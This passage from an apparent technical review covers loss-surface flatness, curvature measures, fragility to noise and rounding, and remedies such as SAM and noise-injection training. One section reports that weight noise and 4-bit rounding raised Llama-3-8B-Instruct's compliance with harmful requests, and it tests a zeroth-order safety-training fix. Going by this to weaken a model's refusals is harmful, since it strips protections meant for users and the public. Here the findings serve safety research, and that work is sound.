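The noise formula, which implies that the rise in loss grows with the square of σ, fits at least one real language model well. The perplexities that Liu and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B at σ = 1, 1.5 and 2 correspond to rises in loss of 0.226, 0.516 and 0.919, and dividing each by σ² gives 0.226, 0.229 and 0.230. (If their σ is in thousandths, the trace is about 460,000 and the average curvature about 0.00006.) So this model's loss has no flat region that ends in a sudden rise. The basins described in the previous section appear in scores that count each answer as right or wrong.

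### Measured curvatures

For a large model the full table is out of reach. A network with 120 billion weights has a Hessian with more than 10²² entries. But multiplying the Hessian by a chosen direction v takes only two gradient calculations, one on each side of the current weights:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε.

The Lanczos algorithm is a standard way to estimate the spectrum from a few such products. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) applied it to language models with up to 120 billion weights. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, a few large eigenvalues stood well apart from the rest, but only when the step size ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. With much smaller or larger steps, the spectrum looked like that of a table of random numbers.

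Researchers can compute the whole spectrum for small networks. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) does this for a simplified GPT trained on a letter-shifting task using Shakespeare's text. The largest eigenvalue was about 217, and most of the others were close to zero.

The loss Hessian of OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights had very large negative eigenvalues on Wikipedia text. The loss curves downward along those directions, so the model was not at a minimum for that text. Granziol and Juarev call the result only indicative, since they don't know how OpenAI trained the model. They also ran only ten steps of the procedure. Still, "minimum" only loosely describes where large models end up. Away from a minimum the slopes aren't zero, and the short step that raises the loss most follows the slope, whatever the curvature. The slopes don't affect the average change in loss under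 random noise, because their terms cancel.

The estimate also depends on how much text it uses. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reports that cutting the sample from 1% of the training data to 0.01% raised the largest eigenvalue and produced more negative curvature. Granziol and Juarev saw no meaningful change when they made their sample 30 times larger, so the estimates seem to stabilize once there is enough data.

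They also tested how much a network's layers interact. They multiplied the Hessian by a random direction, repeated this with the direction set to zero outside one layer, and compared the two results within that layer. Leaving out the other layers gave an average error of 94% in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and 121% in a fine-tuned coding model with 1.3 billion weights. These interactions don't affect the average damage from independent noise, which depends on the Hessian's trace and therefore only on its diagonal entries, but they can matter a great deal for changes that training coordinates across layers.

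*Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a forum post, explains why so many curvatures are near zero. Each output on the training data has a gradient, the direction in weight space that changes that output fastest. A small step perpendicular to all of these gradients changes none of the outputs, so if the network fits its training data exactly, the loss has no curvature in that direction. A network with a million weights and 10,000 training outputs has at least 990,000 independent directions like this. Large language models train on more tokens than they have weights, so this count doesn't guarantee that they have any flat directions. For them, the explanation works only if the gradients of different examples overlap heavily.

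### The flat-minima hypothesis

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that networks at flat minima generalize better to new data from the same source. They called a minimum flat if it lies in a large, connected region of weights where the error stays nearly constant. They argued that a network at a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe, because its weights can be stored less precisely. A weight that can be off by 0.1 without harm needs about 6.6 fewer bits than one that can only be off by 0.001. A network that needs fewer bits is simpler, and a simple network that fits the data is less likely to have memorized accidental patterns in it. They also required the minimum to be equally flat for each weight, as *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) points out.

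*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives another intuition, in which the loss on new data is roughly a randomly perturbed copy of the training loss. If the perturbation shifts the minimum slightly, a network in a wide minimum will still have close to the lowest loss, while the loss of a network in a narrow one may be noticeably higher.

The idea became popular after *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) compared networks trained with small and large batches, where a batch is the set of examples used for each weight update. The small batches held 256 examples and the large ones held a tenth of the training data. To measure sharpness, Keskar and colleagues searched a small box around the final weights for the point with the highest loss. Within the box, each weight w could move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1). The sharpness score is the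 rise in loss at that point, as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 photos | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
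| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 photos | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 photos | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 photos | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

All the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. In every case, the large-batch network was sharper and did worse on new data, but the difference in sharpness poorly predicted the difference in accuracy. On handwritten digits, sharpness differed by a factor of about 170 and accuracy by 0.2 points, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness differed by a factor of nine and accuracy by 3 points.

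Keskar and colleagues sampled the loss around the sharp solutions and found that even there it was fairly flat in most directions, rising quickly in a subspace with around 5% of the dimensions.

*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traced the accuracy gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training, rather than to the geometry of the loss. Adjusting that number closed the gap completely, according to the 2021 survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations*. Sharpness could still be a symptom of too little training, but the batch-size comparison can't show that sharpness causes poor generalization.

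### The rescaling objection

A more basic problem is that the same function can sit at a flat point or a sharp one. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved this for networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. The smallest example has one weight in each of two layers:

f(x) = θ₂ · max(0, θ₁x).

For any positive α, max(0, αz) equals α · max(0, z), so multiplying θ₁ by α and dividing θ₂ by α leaves every output unchanged.

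Suppose the network should output 1 for the input 1, with the loss ½(f(1) − 1)². Every positive pair with θ₁θ₂ = 1 gives zero loss. At such a point, the Hessian has θ₂² and θ₁² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 0, for the direction along the curve of equivalent solutions, and θ₁² + θ₂². The largest curvature is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), which gives the same function with α = 10. Adding 0.05 to the second weight changes the output to 1.05 at (1, 1) and to 1.5 at (10, 0.1).

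In larger networks, multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α divides the curvatures within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second by α². Dinh and colleagues showed that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose λmax is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. The 1997 definition, based on the size of the low-loss region, has the opposite problem of making every minimum of such a network infinitely flat, because the low-loss region around the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1 and its counterparts in larger networks has infinite volume.

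The construction proves that sharp minima can generalize well. It does not show whether flat minima can generalize badly, or whether ordinary training ever produces such lopsided weights.

### Measures that rescaling doesn't change

One reply is to scale the disturbance to the size of each weight. Kwon and colleagues introduced adaptive sharpness in 2021 on this principle. For small noise with standard deviation ρ|θᵢ| on weight i, the average rise in loss is

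(ρ²/2) · Σᵢ Hᵢᵢθᵢ²,

as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, derive. Rescaling multiplies θᵢ² by exactly the factor by which it divides Hᵢᵢ.

Relative flatness, which Henning Petzka and colleagues proposed in the same year, applies the idea to a single layer. Let wₛ be the weights that feed into neuron s of the layer, and let Hₛₜ be the part of the Hessian that pairs the weights of neuron s with those of neuron t. Then

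relative flatness = Σₛ Σₜ (wₛ · wₜ) Tr(Hₛₜ).

Despite the name, a low value means flat. In the two-weight example the various measures come out as follows:

| | θ = (1, 1) | θ = (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest curvature, λmax | 2 | 100.01 |
| Average rise in loss from noise with σ = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Adaptive measure, Σ Hᵢᵢθᵢ² | 2 | 2 |
| Relative flatness of the first layer | 1 | 1 |

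Another fix is to change how distance is measured. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast the model's output probabilities change as the weights move. Two sets of weights that give the same predictions then count as equally sharp.

These replies matter if the aim is to explain generalization, which can't depend on how a function is parameterized. But copying errors act on the weights themselves, so the fiftyfold difference in damage between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) does occur when copying adds noise of a fixed size.

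How much rescaling matters in practice depends on the kind of error. The noise used by Peng and colleagues is proportional to the size of each layer's weights, so it harms both versions of the network equally. Rounding to a floating-point format also causes errors roughly proportional to each weight, since the format keeps a fixed number of significant digits. But Adam, a common training method, moves each weight by a roughly fixed amount per step, so further training with it would change the small weight of a lopsided network proportionally more. Flatness of the actual weights also has practical value in hardware. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) links it to earlier work in which error-tolerant weights let specialized chips use less energy.

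### Flatness and generalization in large comparisons

The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings such as depth and learning rate (the size of each training step), and tested how well 40 measures predicted the gap between training and test performance. Their main score was Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a measure ranks every pair of networks correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it ranks every pair incorrectly.

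Sharpness-based measures did best overall. A worst-case version that accounts for the size of the weights reached τ = 0.48, so it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. The number of weights scored −0.18. Sharpness ranked networks well when they differed in learning rate (0.76) but poorly when they differed in dropout (0.15), which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Averages like these can hide complete failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and looked at each measure's worst setting. Every measure had some change of settings whose effect it predicted wrongly every time. Judging a measure by its worst setting is demanding, but reasonable for a theory of why networks generalize.

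Most of those networks were small. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness, which rescaling can't distort, on newer and larger ones. Among 56 image transformers with test errors between 22% and 37%, sharpness didn't distinguish the more accurate models from the less accurate ones. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds, τ never exceeded 0.04, even though their error rates on one test of unusual sentences ranged from 45% to 95%. Among fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP, flatter ones consistently did worse on unfamiliar kinds of images.

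Sharpness correlated with the learning rate. A high learning rate tends to help a network trained from scratch but can harm one being fine-tuned by overwriting useful features. That would explain why flatness looked helpful in the older studies and harmful for CLIP.

Theoretical work has also produced the counterexamples that Dinh and colleagues left open. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. Flatness provably implies generalization for some combinations of data and architecture, but for others some of the flattest solutions fail on new data. In some of these cases, training methods that seek flatness still found solutions that generalize, so something besides flatness must be helping them. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs problems in which flat solutions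 fail and sharp ones generalize perfectly.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, also point out that a well-regarded measure based on weight noise gave nearly identical values for networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although their test errors clearly differed. Because the measure doesn't reflect how hard a task is, it can't explain much about how well a network performs on that task.

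*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026) goes furthest, arguing from the rescaling objection that flatness can't cause anything. It proposes that the real cause of generalization is "weakness", the volume of possible completions compatible with the network's learned function. Across 100 networks trained on handwritten digits, generalization had a correlation of 0.37 with weakness and −0.23 with sharpness. Weakness therefore accounted for only about 14% of the variation in generalization. The flat-minima hypothesis predicts a negative correlation between sharpness and generalization, so the sharpness result is odd evidence against it, unless the paper's sign convention is reversed.

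The conclusion about causes is too strong. Someone can make a trained network sharp without changing its outputs, so flatness isn't necessary for good generalization, but the flatness that training produces could still be informative. It is harder to dismiss the paper's other result, that the difference in generalization between batch sizes shrank from 1.6% to 0.02% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 60,000 digits.

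In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) prove that relative flatness in the weights of the next-to-last layer protects against adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that fool the model, only close to the original input. Farther away, adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the model is confidently wrong.

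The usual loss for classifiers makes this less surprising. Its curvature with respect to a two-option model's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to one option. This is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. The curvature doesn't depend on which option is correct, so confidence makes the loss flat whether the model is right or wrong. Mutational robustness likewise preserves whatever the network already does, including its mistakes.

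The claim that flatter minima generalize better has not held up in general, though flatness does correlate with generalization in some families of networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review from November, calls the relationship "subtle" but still describes flat minima as robust to changes in the weights. That robustness, unlike better generalization, follows from the definition of a flat minimum.

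### Volume where the curvature is zero

When the loss has zero curvature along a direction, the Hessian doesn't show whether the loss stays constant or rises farther out. It might, for example, rise as the fourth power of the distance, which is negligible at first and steep later. *On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) gives an example in which every minimum looks equally flat because the largest Hessian eigenvalue is always 2, but the fourth-order growth shows that one is flatter than the rest.

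The local learning coefficient (LLC) covers such cases by measuring volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider all the weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it. As ε shrinks toward zero, the volume V of this region shrinks too, and in the simplest case

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). When λ is low, the low-loss volume shrinks slowly as the loss tolerance ε tightens. For the bowl w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the area. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼, and halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the area. At ε = 0.0001, the factor ε^λ is 0.0001 for the bowl and 0.1 for w₁²w₂⁴.

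If all d curvatures are positive, the LLC, λ, is d/2. A direction along which the loss doesn't change contributes nothing, and in simple cases a direction with fourth-power growth contributes ¼ instead of ½. The LLC is therefore a kind of weighted count of the directions that change the loss, with less weight for those where the loss grows more slowly near the minimum. It also equals the number of extra bits needed to describe the weights each time the tolerance halves, which makes it a more careful version of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's idea.

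Nobody can compute the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead take the weights on a random walk near the trained solution, with one pull toward low loss and another back to the starting point. With n training examples, the estimate is n / log n times the average rise in loss during the walk. This resembles the noise experiments, except that the noise spreads farther along flat directions than along steep ones. In networks without ReLU or any other nonlinearity, where the true answer is known, the estimates were accurate for up to 100 million weights.

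In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of each step into the next) all lowered the LLC and raised test accuracy. These are again comparisons between training settings, so the settings could be affecting the LLC and accuracy separately.

Rescaling and other smooth, reversible changes of variables don't change the LLC. In the two-weight example it is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). This is a drawback for studying copying errors, because noise of a fixed size does fifty times as much damage at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). Another drawback is that the LLC describes the limit of very small tolerances, while real copies differ from their originals by a finite amount.

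*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a measure closer to mutational robustness. It estimates the volume of nearby weights whose output probabilities stay close to the original network's, rather than the volume whose loss stays low. The measure therefore depends on the network's behavior, and it works even when the network is not at a minimum of the loss.

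### In what sense trained networks are flat

Trained networks are flat on average over directions, but not in every direction. Random errors spread over millions or billions of directions, most of them nearly harmless, and the trace of the Hessian determines the expected damage. A directed change of the same length can do thousands of times more harm. These claims don't depend on a theory of generalization, and the rescaling objection doesn't affect them as long as the curvatures and the errors refer to the same set of weights.

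A flat loss is also weak evidence that any particular behavior is stable, because the loss is an average over all the text it is measured on. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to a refusal, and a change to the weights raises the loss on those tokens by 5, making each about 150 times less likely. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005, so it would look almost perfectly flat in that direction even though the network had mostly stopped refusing.

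## How training makes a network more or less tolerant of change

The same noise can damage one network more than another of the same size that predicts text equally well, because the curvature of the loss around a network's weights depends on its training. Developers usually choose training settings that give the lowest loss at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Those settings tend to make the network easier to damage by changing its weights.

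### Longer pretraining

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on a standard set of assistant conversations, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did worse than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on science questions. Its overall performance matched that of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", though these losses were small.

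A model with 7 billion weights didn't show the effect at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, while OLMo-1B began to show it at more than 2,000. If the effect depends on this ratio, the larger model would need around 15 trillion tokens to reach the same point, so this result is weak evidence that large models are immune.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had seen more data but also had a lower learning rate. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained new models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Each model's learning rate fell to zero by the end of its run. They added Gaussian noise of the same size to every model's weights. The noise raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained for longer, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity.

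As pretraining continued, the perplexity of the noisy copies first fell and then rose. Early on, the original model improved quickly and noise did little damage, so noisy copies of later checkpoints were better. Eventually the damage grew faster than the original improved, and noisy copies of later checkpoints became worse.

Springer and colleagues derive this curve for a simple two-layer network with no nonlinearity, which learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Let sₙ be the strength of feature n, let each layer have d × d weights, and let the noise on each weight have standard deviation γ. Learning feature n lowers the original's loss by sₙ². It also makes both layers' weights larger, and since each layer multiplies the noise in the other, it adds 2dγ²sₙ to the damage. The loss of the noisy copy therefore changes by

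(2dγ² − sₙ) · sₙ.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold 2dγ² is 0.5:

| Strength of the newly learned feature | Change in original's loss | Added damage from noise | Change in noisy copy's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | +1 | −3 |
| 1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.36 | +0.3 | −0.06 |
| 0.3 | −0.09 | +0.15 | +0.06 |

Features weaker than the threshold improve the original network but make its noisy copies worse. More noise raises the threshold, so the upturn comes earlier, as it did in the experiments.

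Fine-tuning the small models at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Springer and colleagues also chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model. Even then, with enough pretraining, perplexity on general text got worse after fine-tuning on four of the six datasets, and performance on the new task got worse on two.

### The learning-rate explanation

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, attribute most of the increase in fragility to the learning rate. They rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six open model families to 3 or 4 bits and measured the relative rise in loss. The models had up to 32 billion weights and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens.

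SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, is the most informative case because its developers used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens before lowering it. The error from rounding rose early in training, stayed fairly level while the learning rate was constant, and jumped when it fell. This suggests that more data alone does not make a model fragile, since the error would then have climbed steadily over those 10 trillion tokens.

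Sensitivity to noise and damage from fine-tuning can both rise when the learning rate falls. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) added Gaussian noise to checkpoints and measured how much their predictions changed. For SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-weight Apertus, sensitivity was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when it fell. The damage from fine-tuning SmolLM3 jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues find this match in timing convincing but say they can't strictly claim causation.

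A plausible mechanism is that a lower learning rate lets the weights settle where the curvature is higher. Along a direction with curvature h, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights move away from the minimum. The highest curvature at which training can settle is therefore 200 at η = 0.01 and 2,000 at η = 0.001. Language models use more complicated training methods, so this limit doesn't apply to them exactly. Still, when Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured curvature in a model with 160 million weights, both the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose abruptly as the learning rate fell.

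They use this to challenge two 2024 scaling laws, from Kumar and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues, in which rounding does more damage the more data a model has seen. If those laws held, rounding would become less practical as datasets grew. Kumar and colleagues used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls along half a cosine wave, and Ouyang and colleagues compared checkpoints taken at different token counts. In both cases, the learning rate changed along with the amount of data.

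Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced the Kumar result with the cosine schedule. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the damage from rounding grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and didn't grow at all in one with 160 million. They also stopped training a 160-million-weight model at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate before each stop, and the error from rounding was about the same at every point.

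### Data or schedule?

This objection still partly applies to the controlled runs in Springer and colleagues. Every model finished at a learning rate of zero, so differences in the final rate can't explain the result. But a cosine schedule stretches with the length of the run. The rate is below a tenth of its peak for roughly the last fifth of training, which is 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest run and 26 billion in the longest. The longer runs therefore had both more data and far more training at low rates, and the experiment can't separate the two. It does show that, under a widely used schedule, longer pretraining produces a more fragile model.

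The opposing evidence shows that the damage depends heavily on the learning-rate schedule, but it is weaker evidence that the amount of training data has no effect. SmolLM3's developers lowered the learning rate only once, after about 10 trillion tokens, so its checkpoints can't show whether the jump would have been smaller after 1 trillion. The experiment that lowered the rate at several points stopped at 100 billion tokens, or 625 per weight. Even in that experiment, the error rose slightly while the rate was constant.

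Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a model with 60 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per weight. With standard training, rounding the weights did the most damage at the largest token counts, under both the cosine and the warmup-stable-decay schedules. But the decay phase in the warmup-stable-decay runs was always 10% of training, so longer runs also had longer decay phases. Separating the effect of token count from that of decay length would require runs with a fixed decay length and constant phases of very different lengths, up to thousands of tokens per weight.

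The most likely explanation is that lowering the learning rate triggers most of the fragility and the amount of data affects the size of the jump in fragility, at least in small models trained for a very long time.

### Keeping the learning rate high

The simplest way to make a model less fragile may be to train it at a higher learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave similar losses before rounding, but the higher rate gave a lower loss afterward. Rounding moved the weights farther in models trained at higher rates but did less harm, because the loss surface around those weights was flatter.

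Watts and colleagues raised the peak learning rate to ten times the value that gave the best unmodified model. Damage from 4-bit rounding kept falling, but the unmodified model got worse. Shortening the decay phase involved a similar tradeoff. A decay lasting 20% of training gave the best unmodified model, while 5%, the shortest they tried, led to the least forgetting for a given amount of learning in fine-tuning.

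Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights without the decay phase. Before fine-tuning, their loss was 0.07 and 0.13 higher, respectively, than with the best decaying schedule. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher on average across three tests. A gain of 0.3 points could easily be chance, but the constant rate did better after fine-tuning in all six comparisons, including one at 2 trillion tokens. Measured by the trace of the Hessian, the models trained with decay were two to three times as sharp.

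### Averaging checkpoints

At a high constant learning rate, the weights keep bouncing between the walls of a valley in the loss landscape, so any single checkpoint has a somewhat higher loss than the valley floor. Lowering the learning rate shrinks the bounces. Averaging several recent checkpoints also cancels much of the bouncing, without giving the weights time to settle into a sharper region.

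Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tried this on a model with 160 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens at a constant rate. At full precision, the averaged weights beat the individual checkpoints but not the versions with a lowered rate. After rounding to 3 bits, the averaged weights had a lower loss than all of those versions. Averaging checkpoints from OLMo-1B's public training run also gave a model that beat the final release both before and after rounding. The method needs storage for the checkpoints but hardly any extra computation. (Averages of separately trained copies of OLMo 2 likewise lost less from rounding than any of the copies did.)

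### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes flatness part of the training goal. It looks for weights θ at which the loss stays low even after the worst move of length ρ. Finding the exact worst move at every step would take too long, so each update approximates it in two parts:

1. Compute the gradient at θ and take a temporary step uphill, to θ′ = θ + ρ · ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖.
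2. Compute the gradient again at θ′, return to θ, and step downhill using that second gradient: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ′).

Suppose a single weight is 0.01 away from the bottom of a valley with curvature h, and ρ is 0.05. The ordinary gradient is 0.01h. SAM instead uses the gradient at the temporary position, 0.06 from the bottom, which is 0.06h. The difference of 0.05h is 5 in a valley with curvature 100 and only 0.05 in one with curvature 1, so SAM makes it harder for the weights to settle in sharp valleys.

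Watts and colleagues fine-tuned their longest-trained 60-million-weight models on computer code and measured how much the pretraining loss rose. For models that learned the code equally well, the loss rose by 0.5 with standard training and by 0.1 with SAM. SAM also cut the damage from 4-bit rounding by a factor of two to three at high token counts and reduced damage from Gaussian noise.

Watts and colleagues found that SAM models forgot less than the other models even when pretraining loss was equal. They made this comparison because SAM learns a little more slowly, so its benefit might have come only from acting like a shorter run. Fine-tuning also moved the SAM models along directions with lower curvature, which fits how SAM is meant to work.

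SAM's second gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Using SAM only while the learning rate falls, for the last 10% of training, adds about 10% and keeps much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues tested this at a larger scale. They trained OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard method. Before any changes, the SAM version averaged slightly lower on a set of benchmarks, at 42.9 against 43.2 for the standard version. It lost 40% less performance from 4-bit rounding, and 22 to 35% less from fine-tuning on two math datasets and one of general instructions, but no less from fine-tuning on a music dataset.

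### Training with injected noise

A more direct approach is to add noise during training. At each step, the training program computes the loss and gradient with fresh random noise added to the weights, then applies the update to the clean weights. This minimizes the average loss under noise. Since the damage from small noise is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, the method trades a little accuracy for a lower trace.

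Engineers use it mainly for analog chips, which store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. The conductances are slightly wrong when first written, and then they drift. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) reports simulations in which the accuracy of the 14-billion-weight Phi-4 fell from 74.4% to 27.0% one day after the model was written to such a chip. Part of that loss comes from the low-precision circuits that read out the results, and the rest from errors in the weights.

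Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, trained Phi-3-mini and a small Llama model to tolerate analog noise. With that noise, both performed about as well as noise-free versions with 4-bit weights. They also tolerated rounding for ordinary digital chips, so robustness to one kind of change carried over to another. The method required further training on billions of tokens.

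*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) describes a version that takes fewer resources because it trains only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to each weight matrix. Llama 3.1 8B, trained this way with 6.7% noise, scored 75.3% on a common-sense test at 4% noise, against 78.9% for the noiseless digital model. At 6.7% noise it scored 67.7%, so a model can still lose accuracy at the noise level it was trained with.

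The benefit can also shrink when the real errors differ from those in training. According to *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025), networks often fail to carry their robustness over to noise with a different size or distribution, or to noise that changes over time. But Chen and colleagues, who mapped the basins in Llama, Qwen and Mistral, report that explicitly training for robustness to Gaussian noise also reduced forgetting in later fine-tuning.

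Some of the same protection is available without training. Karfakis and Gupta multiply each weight matrix by fixed rotations before storing it and undo the rotations digitally when the model runs, so the ideal outputs don't change, as with the rescaling of ReLU networks. The rotations spread out a few unusually large weights. On an analog chip, the largest weight in an array sets the scale for all the others, so lowering it reduces errors throughout the array. Together with a correction for the average input, the rotations brought Phi-4 back to 72.2%, though the method requires some extra digital arithmetic.

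### Zeroth-order safety training

These methods protect general ability, and refusals may need separate treatment. Liu and colleagues, who had found that noise and rounding made Llama-3-8B-Instruct more compliant with harmful requests, tried to reduce the effect with zeroth-order training, which estimates the slope of the loss without computing a gradient. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction v.
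2. Measure the safety loss at θ + βv and at θ − βv, where β is a small number.
3. Move the weights along v toward the side with the lower loss, in proportion to the difference.

Averaged over many random directions, these steps follow the slope of the loss of noisy copies. The method converges slowly, so Liu and colleagues first ran 100 steps of ordinary safety training and then added a short zeroth-order phase. They restricted that phase to the layers where noise and rounding raised the safety loss most. Averaged over their three graders, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with was:

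| Change to the model | Original | After ordinary safety training | After the zeroth-order phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 20.7% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| Weights and intermediate results rounded to 4 bits | 34.7% | 23.8% | 19.1% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary safety training. The zeroth-order phase helps noticeably with rounding but barely with weight noise, which is odd because the method works by adding noise to the weights. In a version without layer selection, compliance under weight noise hardly changed by any grader's measure.

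The zeroth-order phase adds only 13% to the time for safety training and needs about a third of the peak memory. Ten zeroth-order steps also reduced compliance more than ten further ordinary steps did, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gain. The ordinary safety training had the larger drawback, raising perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4.

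## Random changes that improve a model at some task

Evolution depends on the mutations that help an organism. If random noise sometimes improves a network, copying errors combined with selection could change what a model is good at, as well as degrade it. The basins around trained networks show only that a fair amount of noise does little harm. Researchers have disagreed since early 2026 about how often noise improves a network.

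### How often noise helps

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added noise up to 1,000 times to each of several Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and tested every copy. They define solution density as the probability that noise raises a score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = Pr( s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ),

where s is the score on a task and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every weight. They used σ = 0.001, a size at which Chen and colleagues found the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 almost unharmed.

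With m = 0, the density is the share of copies that do at least as well as the original. In sets of 500 copies, this share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target.

Much of this rise probably reflects greater tolerance of noise. If noise had no effect on ability, about half of the copies would still score at or above the original by chance, which is not far from the observed 60 or 64%. The smallest Qwen2.5 has no real basin, and noise makes nearly all of its copies worse. The share of copies that beat the original by at least 5 points also rose with model size, which is better evidence of improvement. Chance contributes to that figure too, because the models chose their tokens partly at random, so even an exact copy would have scored a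 little differently each time.

### Specialists

According to Gan and Isola, the improved copies are specialists, better at one task and worse at others. To measure this, they tested 500 copies of each model on seven tasks: four kinds of math, programming, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. They ranked the copies on each task and computed the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks. Their measure, spectral discordance, is

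D = 1 − (average correlation between two tasks).

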